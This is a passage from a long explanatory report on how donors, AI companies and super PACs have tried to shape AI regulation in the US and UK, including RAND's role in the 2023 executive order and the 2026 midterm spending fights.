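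Charities that advise donors rate the programme highly. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, Horizon had placed every fellow, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. Those are good results for a training programme, but they don't show that any law changed. Nobody seems to have traced a clause in a federal law to a Horizon fellow, and Congress never passed a licensing law. The fellows may influence policy less directly, through the questions senators ask at hearings. The programme has also outlasted the administration that critics had in mind. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* (2026) announces a new "rapid response" fellowship for people who want to work on AI security in government soon.

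### RAND and the executive order of October 2023

A stronger case for donors' influence involves the RAND Corporation, a Californian think tank that has advised the US military since the 1940s. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 to work on risks from advanced AI, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The grant was small compared with RAND's annual income of several hundred million dollars, but large for its work on AI.

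In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October. Cruz, then the committee's senior Republican, wrote in his letter that, according to this reporting, a senior information scientist and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked mainly on section 4. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, saying RAND had supplied initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND has also said that its president, Jason Matheny, had no personal role in crafting the order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) includes RAND's general defence that its job is to research important subjects and share the results.

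Section 4 came closest to the catastrophic-risk camp's concerns. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a very powerful model and to hand over the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations, more than anyone was publicly known to have used to train a model at the time. The section also covered testing standards and the danger that AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

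Cruz also found that the order contained all six policy recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before Biden signed it. The match suggests that RAND may have persuaded the White House, but Alstott may instead have recommended what he knew officials were already planning. Other experts were also proposing safety tests and reports to the government, and in July seven leading companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release.

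RAND says it contributed text, and the dispute is over how much. Nobody has published the drafts, and without them it is impossible to tell what section 4 would have contained if Open Philanthropy had not funded RAND.

Donors to the catastrophic-risk camp probably helped to add their subject to the order, but they didn't push the other subjects out. Seven more sections dealt with innovation and competition, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and cooperation abroad. In the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Biden promised workers a "seat at the table", including through collective bargaining. These sections covered concerns set out in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and shared by the civil-rights and labour leaders whom Vice President Harris had met in July.

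The Washington Examiner has since obtained documents about an earlier appointment, made while Matheny held senior posts in the Biden White House (March 2021 to June 2022). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits, to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET, the Georgetown think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all its funding. Buchanan worked on AI policy and on limiting exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to continue those limits.

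Georgetown kept paying Buchanan while he worked in the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the money came from taxpayers rather than Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had hired AI experts under the same law. Open Philanthropy had helped earlier, by funding jobs in which people like Buchanan could become the obvious candidates for such posts.

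Cruz went further in his letter, calling Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI and arguing that the order protected established companies. That description is wrong, because Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. But several of the personal connections he listed were real. While RAND was working on the order, Matheny was a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's board, though he stepped down that December, well before Cruz wrote. Tasha McCauley, a RAND scientist, sat on OpenAI's board. Her role there is weak evidence of OpenAI's commercial influence, because she was one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023.

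Any gains the donors made from the order were brief. Trump revoked it and then, on 23 January 2025, told officials to end the measures Biden had adopted to regulate advanced AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

### Access without a law in the United Kingdom

The British government was more receptive to the catastrophic-risk camp than the American government was, but it has still not introduced a bill on the most capable models.

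In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that treated existential risk as improbable and left AI to existing regulators. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had recently warned of "God-like AI" in the Financial Times, to chair a taskforce with £100 million to spend. In September the taskforce named four partner organisations, three of which had received money from donors linked to effective altruism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that Jaan Tallinn's fund supports, was arranging to lend its head of AI policy to the science department for one day a week. It had also co-written a paper exploring licences for the most powerful models, with contributors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and other organisations, and presented it to the prime minister's advisers.

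A government spokesperson denied that effective altruism was steering policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher in the movement, doubted that its lobbying had suddenly improved. He said groups like his had petitioned ministers for years, and he thought the world had simply got worse.

Sunak hosted his summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments including those of the United States and China signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI, and leading companies made a voluntary agreement to let public bodies test their models. A week earlier, Sunak had said that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand. In February 2024 his government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation, once it understood the risks better.

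Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in its first King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans, but didn't include a bill. Ministers then kept postponing one. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 lists no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator, mainly because of AI's effects on people's rights.

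Sunak could set up a taskforce and an institute and convene a summit without new legislation, and the camp's access to him and his advisers helped to produce all three. Passing a bill required ministers who were willing to spend parliamentary time on it and to annoy American companies and, after January 2025, an American president hostile to AI regulation. Ministers also needed a reason to act quickly, and few British voters were demanding a bill. Some of the camp's access had depended on Sunak, who left office eight months after the summit. The companies also had access, and voluntary testing suited their interests.

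### How industry's access compares

Critics of donors such as Open Philanthropy often overlook how much more the big technology companies spend on lobbying. Lazzaro puts the combined federal lobbying bill of five of them (Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple and Amazon) at almost $69 million for 2022. That total covered taxes, competition law and much else besides AI, but it was more than three times the rough estimate of $20 million a year for the catastrophic-risk camp's direct advocacy.

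The newer AI companies spend less. OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $1.76 million in 2024 to about $3 million in 2025, according to Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed*. Horizon spent a similar amount, $2.66 million, in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

Lobbying totals don't include personal access to officials, which can matter more. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts that the Trump administration briefly considered licensing the most powerful models in the spring of 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May under which the government would review such models before release. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks called him to argue that a 90-day review would slow American laboratories in their race with China, and he cancelled the signing ceremony hours beforehand, according to R&D World. The order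 he signed on 2 June asks developers to submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reports that several companies had planned to send executives to the cancelled ceremony, so the industry was not united against the original order.

Altman has similar access. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence on government, points out that he gave $1 million to Trump's second inaugural fund and travelled with him to the Gulf in May 2025. That December, shortly after Altman and OpenAI wrote in favour of overriding state AI laws, Trump ordered agencies to challenge those he considered burdensome. The timing doesn't show that Altman caused the order, because several of Trump's advisers already wanted it.

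Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of lobbying, counted 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, up to that autumn. Companies and trade associations attended 84 of them, civil-society groups 12 and academics one. The count excludes meetings with junior officials, who do much of the drafting. Meeting counts are also a poor guide to results, since the EU adopted its AI Act the following year with duties for general-purpose models that many of those companies had opposed.

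In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 American states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 had published reports. They scored how fully each report discussed AI's benefits and risks in nine areas, from health to farming, giving zero for no mention, one for a passing mention and two for real discussion. Benefits scored higher overall. On government services, for example, the reports earned 30 of a possible 36 points for benefits and 21 for risks.

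Most of the committees' reports gave industry a larger role than labour or community organisations. New Jersey's committee took advice from 35 people outside its membership, including 19 from companies, 11 from universities and three from civic groups.

The team also compared the reports with research on AI's risks. Eleven of the 18 reports mentioned unfair discrimination, and three mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. None mentioned AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, a danger that appears in 48 per cent of the research they used. Part of that gap arises because they compared general reports with papers chosen for cataloguing risks. But if companies were using their committee seats to spread fear of runaway AI, at least one committee would probably have written about it. Most of these reports date from 2023 and 2024, so they may not reflect what companies tell state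 officials now.

Companies can also pay for advocacy that doesn't carry their name. In October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill on chatbots and children that the advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner*. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, OpenAI proposed a rival one, and in January 2026 they merged the two. Common Sense Media (2026) described the merged measure as the most comprehensive effort of its kind in the country. Other children's groups objected that it would shield AI companies from liability, and its backers turned to the state legislature.

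In March the new Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition emailed children's organisations to ask them to endorse a list of policies, including age checks and limits on advertising. Organisers told the San Francisco Standard that the emails hadn't made clear that OpenAI was funding the coalition. Lawyers working for OpenAI had founded it, according to Futurism, and at least two groups left when they found out. Josh Golin of the children's group FairPlay, who had declined to join, said he didn't want OpenAI to write its own rules for dealing with children. According to *Le groupe qui milite en faveur de l'obligation de vérification de l'âge*, the coalition's members and an OpenAI executive replied that they were fighting for the country's strictest law on children's safety and AI.

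The policies were fairly uncontroversial, which makes the lack of disclosure harder to understand. A legislator who sees a list of children's charities under a proposal will reasonably assume that the charities came up with it. OpenAI has also supported the cause openly. In *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*, published in November 2026, it pledged $2 million for research.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

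The suspicion that companies welcome regulation that hurts their rivals is older than AI. The economist Bruce Yandle, then at the US Federal Trade Commission, illustrated it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the Sunday bans on alcohol sales in some American states and counties. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained a day without legal competition. Yandle argued that regulation lasts when it has both kinds of supporter. The Baptists supply a public justification, and the bootleggers, who may never meet them, supply money and quiet political help.

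Yandle also gave a modern example, from the 1970s, when environmentalists wanted cleaner air. Congress and regulators required new coal-fired power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the stations burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Producers of dirtier eastern coal benefited, because the rule removed much of the reason to switch to western coal.

Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology start-ups, applied the model to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). In his account, the Baptists sincerely feared catastrophe, while the bootleggers were chief executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" protected from start-ups and freely available models. He suspected that some apparent Baptists were also bootleggers, paid by universities and activist groups to raise the alarm. In October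 2025 Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.

Both men had invested in technology companies that strict rules might restrain, and Andreessen had long sat on the board of Meta, which publishes models that others can download. These interests don't make the charge false, just as owning shares doesn't make a chief executive's warning about AI false.

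Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Sacks that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among his company's most important customers. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Michael Levine, had answered a similar charge in 2023 by saying that people inspired by effective altruism had warned about AI before today's leading laboratories existed, and that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation despite companies' objections.

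Neither side can prove what somebody else's motives are. But the charge does predict which rules a large company should support, because the company gains only from some of them:

net gain = profit won from rivals the rule shuts out − cost of compliance − cost of delay

Suppose that compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but half the revenue of a start-up with $40 million. Suppose also that without these compliance costs, start-ups would take $50 million of the large company's annual profit, and that reviews before release would cost the large company $100 million in delayed sales.

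| Rule (invented figures) | Profit won from rivals | Compliance | Delay | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for every developer, issued quickly | $50m | $20m | $0 | +$30m |
| Same duties, small developers exempt | $0 | $20m | $0 | −$20m |
| 90-day review of every developer's new models | $50m | $20m | $100m | −$70m |

On these figures, a selfish large company would support the quick licence and oppose both other rules. A company whose leaders sincerely feared catastrophe might support all three. Start-ups and their investors would probably oppose the licence most strongly, but could accept duties from which they are exempt.

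Companies' actions in 2023 only partly fit the prediction. Altman asked senators for a licensing system, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed one the same month. But Altman also wanted to spare small developers, which would remove most of the advantage. IBM's witness at the same hearing preferred to regulate particular uses of AI, and Meta opposed restrictions on models that anyone can download. This disagreement among large companies suggests that size alone does not determine a company's interest. Time reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had asked European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

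Musk and Zuckerberg also run large AI developers, and in May 2026 their calls helped to defeat a 90-day review, as the bottom row predicts. This is evidence against the idea that the largest companies generally want strict rules for advanced AI, but not against the idea that they follow their own interests.

Anthropic's interests are harder to classify. It endorsed SB 53, a California law that exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million from its heaviest duties, and Amodei cited that exemption in his reply to Sacks. According to the table, such a law should have hurt Anthropic. A sceptic could answer that the law mainly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and that because Anthropic already published such plans, compliance would cost it little, while a less careful rival of similar size would have to spend more. Anthropic's support is therefore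 consistent with both a sincere fear of catastrophe and a wish to burden its large competitors, but it doesn't fit Sacks's complaint about start-ups very well.

The 2023 executive order also looks poorly suited to serving a cartel. Its reporting threshold applied first to the biggest developers, and Biden also used the order to promise action on the risk of dominant firms using chips, computing power and data to disadvantage competitors. Critics who favor light regulation reasonably reply that a fixed threshold would catch smaller companies as computing got cheaper. Trump revoked the order before anyone could see whether that would happen.

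Some critics in the present-harms camp argue that companies gain influence from warnings about future AI, rather than a barrier against rivals. Mhairi Aitken, an ethics researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, argued in 2023 that talk of dangers from "frontier" models gives governments a reason to invite the companies that build them. If she is right, we would expect companies to welcome summits, voluntary tests and promises about future models, but resist binding duties on products they already sell. The British record fits this better than it fits Andreessen's cartel theory. However, almost any company would prefer voluntary commitments to binding ones, even if nobody were talking about extinction.

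In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei and colleagues (2024) asked 17 AI policy experts what capture would look like in the United States. The experts mostly feared that industry would obtain no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Only the last resembles what Andreessen described. Asked how companies exert influence, 15 of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy, and ten mentioned the industry's hold over academic research. Nine mentioned companies' control of information, which matters because officials often know only what a developer tells them about its models. These are informed opinions from a small group, and Wei and colleagues didn't measure whether industry influence had changed any policy.

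The proposed remedies included more technical expertise inside government and independent funding for people outside the industry who study AI. Horizon exists to supply that expertise. Open Philanthropy supplied much of the funding for outside researchers, but its independence is doubtful given Moskovitz's early stake in Anthropic.

Companies can also attach themselves to causes more popular than preventing catastrophe. Children's safety did far better than extinction in the message test of October 2025, and five months later a coalition funded by OpenAI was asking children's charities for their endorsement. Yandle's Baptists had reached their views without the bootleggers' help, whereas some of the charities the coalition approached did not know whose proposal they were supporting.

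## Campaign money for and against AI regulation

AI investors and companies also spend money on elections, hoping to influence who sits in Congress and what members dare to propose. In the November 2026 US midterms, two networks of political committees campaigned over AI regulation. Investors and executives who want few rules funded one network, while Anthropic and people worried about AI's dangers funded much of the other.

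Both networks relied on super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but each network also includes a nonprofit that can pay for political advertising without naming its donors.

### The Fairshake model

Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry, showed in 2024 how a group with one narrow interest might influence a whole legislature. It built up a very large fund and spent more than $40 million against one prominent critic, Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*. Brown lost, and other members of Congress could conclude that a fight over cryptocurrency wasn't worth the risk.

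Fairshake's advertisements typically don't mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed. Few people vote on that issue, so advertisements about other issues are likely to sway more voters. The network also has separate committees for Republican and Democratic candidates, which lets it offer to help both parties as well as threaten them.

A legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill that such a group dislikes faces a simple calculation:

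expected cost = chance of becoming the target × votes lost as the target

Suppose the group can afford to attack ten of the 200 legislators who might sponsor the bill, and that an attack takes six percentage points off the target's vote. Each legislator then faces an expected loss of 0.3 points. It makes sense for a legislator who would gain only 0.1 points from sponsoring the bill not to sponsor it, but the threat should fail against one who would gain a full point. The method therefore works best on issues that matter a lot to donors and very little to voters.

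Transformer reports that many people credit Fairshake with producing the most pro-cryptocurrency Congress ever. Brown might have lost in Ohio anyway, because the state had become strongly Republican. Even so, Fairshake could influence other legislators as long as they believed it could end their careers.

This method was always harder to apply to AI than to cryptocurrency. Weigel (2025) pointed out in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that few Americans own cryptocurrency, while anger about AI was growing faster than many in both parties had expected.

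### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future began in August 2025 as an acknowledged copy of Fairshake. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been Fairshake's spokesman, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). It has a committee for Democratic candidates called Think Big, one for Republicans called American Mission, and a nonprofit called Build American AI.

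Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given Leading the Future $50 million by the end of March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. Smaller donors included Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, and the investor Ron Conway. The network says it wants a "national regulatory framework" for AI, a phrase NOTUS calls a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws.

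Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, supports three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and one named Public First that can support either party. The network wants more transparency from the leading AI developers and generally defends state laws. Carson has said he could accept a national law that overrides them if it dealt with the problems comprehensively, according to an article reposted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

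Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. By September the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic later clarified that the February gift could not pay for election advertisements, so the network's super PACs needed other donors, some of whom remain unknown. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network, and the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike gave $100,000 to each of its two party committees. Some of this money appears in filings listed in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026).

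The restriction makes it misleading to describe every Public First campaign advertisement as Anthropic's. The donation still helps the campaigns indirectly, because a group with $20 million for public education can spend more of its other donations on elections.

A third group, Guardrails Alliance, started in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future and similar groups. Shaunna Thomas founded it. Meta also set up its own committees, but by late June they had spent only about $1.9 million, all in state races.

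### Advertisements about something else

Both AI networks copied Fairshake's habit of running advertisements on subjects unrelated to its cause. Leading the Future's first advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, called him a "Trump conservative" and never directly mentioned AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In Oregon, Leading the Future praised Representative Val Hoyle for standing up to big pharmaceutical companies. A Public First advertisement for Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah quoted Trump's praise of her. ArcaMax described the text of such advertisements as generic.

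This approach may win elections, but it makes the results hard to interpret. A voter who chose Hoyle because of drug companies expressed no opinion about AI, and Hoyle has no particular reason to think they did. The spending attracted more attention to AI than the advertisements did. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded in June that the industry's money had made AI a more visible issue for voters, nearly the opposite of what a group using Fairshake's method should want.

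### The Alex Bores primary

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, a 35-year-old computer engineer and member of the New York State Assembly. Bores had been the lead sponsor of the state's law on advanced AI, and was running for the Manhattan congressional seat of Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June 2026 would effectively decide the seat.

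The network promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who, in its view, played politics with American leadership in AI, according to a report reposted by Encode. Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, which one of the network's donors had co-founded. Bores said he had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

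Bores was already unlikely to win when Leading the Future entered the race, with odds of 10 per cent on the prediction market Kalshi. His main rival, Micah Lasher, was a protégé of Nadler and a former policy director for Governor Kathy Hochul, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores.

The attack brought Bores national publicity and wealthy allies. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* tracked the main committees' reported spending, most of which came in June.

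| Date in 2026 | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 June | $4.1 million | $3.0 million |
| 5 June | $6.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 13 June | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| 19 June | $8.2 million | $8.3 million |
| Final total | $8.2 million | $13.2 million |

Other supporters of AI regulation brought the total on Bores's side to more than $19 million. You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive and Anthropic investor Chris Larsen, spent $3.3 million. DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism, spent $2.5 million. Employees of AI companies also gave more than $450,000 directly to his campaign.

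Lasher won with about 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 34 or 35 per cent. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, came third with 10.8 per cent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*.

The AI money probably did not decide the result. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind. In May, when the networks had spent only about a quarter of their eventual total, polls showed a gap of four points or less, and some had Bores ahead. He then lost by four or five points. The roughly $20 million spent after the May polls may have cancelled out, or it may have persuaded hardly anyone. Without the attack, Bores would have faced fewer hostile advertisements but also received less attention and far less help.

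Lasher did not seem to be an ally of the industry either. WYSU (2026) reported that he had co-sponsored the same state law without attracting an attack like the one on Bores. He also supported a national moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the companies behind both networks that he wouldn't be "taking my cues from either of you". A legislator watching the race could reasonably conclude that it was safe to vote for AI regulation as long as someone else led the effort.

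Before the vote, Bores warned that the spending would deter other legislators. Afterward, he said his opponents had wanted to make people afraid but had instead learned how ready people were to push back. Leading the Future did not celebrate, and Vlasto issued a general statement about wanting strong safeguards and a national framework. The network does not seem to have spent money against any other candidate for Congress.

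The network lost support because of its victory. Brockman dropped plans to give a second $25 million after heavy criticism from OpenAI's employees, according to a Bloomberg report on NDTV Profit. In mid-October Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. He started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. Fairshake's donors had faced no comparable backlash over Brown, perhaps because few people who work in cryptocurrency think their industry needs strict regulation.

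### How much the networks spent

Published totals for the two networks differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

Leading the Future and its affiliates announced by April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The main committee's report to the FEC (2026) shows only $75.5 million, of which $50.3 million was raised in 2025 and $25.2 million between January and March 2026. The rest may be in the nonprofit, which doesn't have to report its donors, or may have been pledges. Bloomberg described the $140 million as money "committed", and Brockman's withdrawal shows that a committed donation may never arrive.

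Later filings also suggest that fundraising slowed. The main committee had $51.1 million at the end of March. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that by the end of June the committee had transferred $20 million to Think Big and American Mission and had $31.5 million left. It can't have raised much more in those three months than it spent on everything besides the transfers.

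Estimates of spending vary for similar reasons.

| Measure | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total that Bloomberg reported after the election | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spending for or against federal candidates in FEC records, to late October | About $35 million | About $24 million |

Public First reported spending $63 million in total. By that measure it outspent its rival, but it spent far less directly for or against candidates. The larger totals can include money for state races, general advertising about AI, running costs and gifts to other committees. Public First, for example, gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Congress. The late October figures also leave out the last days of the campaign.

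Bloomberg put Public First's spending in support of Bores at $15 million, but Jobs and Democracy reported about $13 million to the FEC. The other $2 million may have gone through other groups or into costs that don't count as direct spending on a candidate. The figure for spending against him, about $8 million, is consistent across reports.

News reports also disagreed about how much Leading the Future's network spent in South Carolina, where it supported the Republican senator Darline Graham. Bloomberg put the spending at more than $4.1 million, other reports at $4.8 million, and one at just over $2 million. The lowest figure covers only American Mission. Building the Future, a new super PAC, spent another $2.51 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which brings the total close to $4.8 million. Committees must report late spending on candidates within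 24 hours, but they report their donors less often. On 1 December the tracker still showed no donations to Building the Future, because the tracker's latest fundraising figures ended on 30 September. Voters in South Carolina could therefore learn from the committee's filings that it supported Graham, but not who was funding it.

Even the highest totals were modest beside other spending on the midterms. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

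### The November 2026 results

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 won, according to Bloomberg's count. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. Two races involving Leading the Future's candidates, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were too close to call at the time, so its final number of wins could differ by one or two.

Leading the Future has the higher win rate, at 85 per cent against 59 per cent, but this is weak evidence of either network's influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. Hoyle, for example, took 78 per cent of the vote in her primary. In Louisiana the network supported Julia Letlow, whom Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described as the frontrunner for both the nomination and a solidly Republican Senate seat.

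The distortion can be large. Suppose that candidates in safe seats win 98 per cent of the time, candidates in contested seats win 40 per cent of the time, and neither network's money changes any votes.

| Network (invented seat numbers) | Safe seats | Contested seats | Expected wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 38 | 10 | 41 of 48 | 86% |
| Public First | 6 | 11 | 10 of 17 | 60% |

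These networks match the real win rates almost exactly without having any effect. A group that wants to look powerful can therefore improve its record by backing more candidates who are sure to win.

Contested races are more informative, but the networks mostly avoided them in November. An Intercept analysis of FEC records, reported by HR NEWS, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future considered primaries a better investment because candidates are less well known then, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Public unease about AI may have been another reason, since a visible connection with the industry could hurt a general-election candidate.

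News reports identify several contested general elections in which one of the networks had supported a candidate, either then or in the primary.

| Race | Candidate and backer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican), Leading the Future | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican), Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (Republican), Leading the Future | Lost |
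| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), Leading the Future | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican), Public First | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Manny Rutinel (Democrat), Public First | Won |
| Pennsylvania, 7th district | Bob Brooks (Democrat), Public First | Won |

The Democrat won all of these races, whichever network had helped. Democrats did very well across the country, even in South Carolina, which Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Party explains these results better than AI money does. The list is incomplete, but UA.News reported that several Republicans whom Public First supported also lost, which fits the same pattern.

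Graham, a Republican in a Republican state, lost despite $4.8 million in support. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), Carson took the defeat as proof that support for data centres can't help a candidate. That goes too far, because although Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, did campaign on technology, including protections for children online and phone-free schools, it was also a terrible year for Republicans.

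A Los Angeles race between two Democrats is more useful evidence because party could not decide it. Representative Jimmy Gomez, whom Leading the Future had endorsed, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres. Guardrails Alliance spent heavily against Gomez and spent $300,000 supporting her. (Two accounts of the same TechCrunch report differ on whether the group spent about $1 million on Gomez alone or on Gomez and Flint together.) The money still may not have been decisive, because a challenger to a sitting congressman usually has many other complaints to campaign on.

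### Effects on the formal agenda

Candidates supported by the super PAC Leading the Future do not always share its position on AI regulation. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main Democratic beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, whom it also supported, was closer to its position, acknowledging concerns about the technology but stressing innovation and competitiveness.

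Some of the winners Public First supported had already worked on AI. Rutinel and Wiener had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws, and both will now be able to introduce federal bills. Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won a primary in North Carolina after the network spent about $1.6 million on her, promised to regulate chatbots and demand technical standards. Maloy has already introduced legislation on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Public First probably influenced the formal agenda most by helping to elect people who would have raised these subjects anyway. Its money is more likely to have mattered in Foushee's close race than in the others.

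A federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate and then survive a possible presidential veto, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. Opponents need to stop a bill at only one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation couldn't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. Even a legislator who disagrees with the network on most things can help it by asking for one important change to a bill.

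But this advantage helps whoever prefers the present law, and Leading the Future also wants to change it. The national law it wants, which would override state AI laws, would need the same 60 votes. If Congress does nothing, companies avoid new federal duties but still have to obey state laws. Public First's allies can therefore block the industry's main request as easily as the industry's allies can block theirs.

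Fairshake's method depends most on making legislators cautious, which is also its hardest effect to measure because a legislator who decides not to sponsor a bill rarely announces it. Nobody appears to have compared legislators' AI bills before and after the attack on Bores, and such a study would also have to account for growing public interest in AI over the same months. In September Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which monitors campaign finance, told Scripps News that the industry's spending was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. After the election Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members would fear their voters much more than the industry's money.

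The November results make Jacquez's view more plausible. Dozens of Democrats won on platforms critical of the technology industry, and Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had made an example of in 2024, was elected to the Senate again after campaigning on unease about data centres. For many legislators, supporting AI regulation now seems to win more votes than an attack would probably lose them. That could change if voters lose interest. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose industry-backed candidates, so legislators may have to consider threats from both sides.

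## The dispute over present harms and future catastrophe

A legislator sponsoring an AI bill has to decide which harms it should address. The present-harms and catastrophic-risk camps both want stronger rules, but prominent members of each have told officials that the other camp worries about the wrong things. The present-harms camp's main accusation is that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does.

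### The case for present harms

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, makes one of the more careful versions of this case. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI carries long-term risks but object to how effective altruists weigh those risks against everything else.

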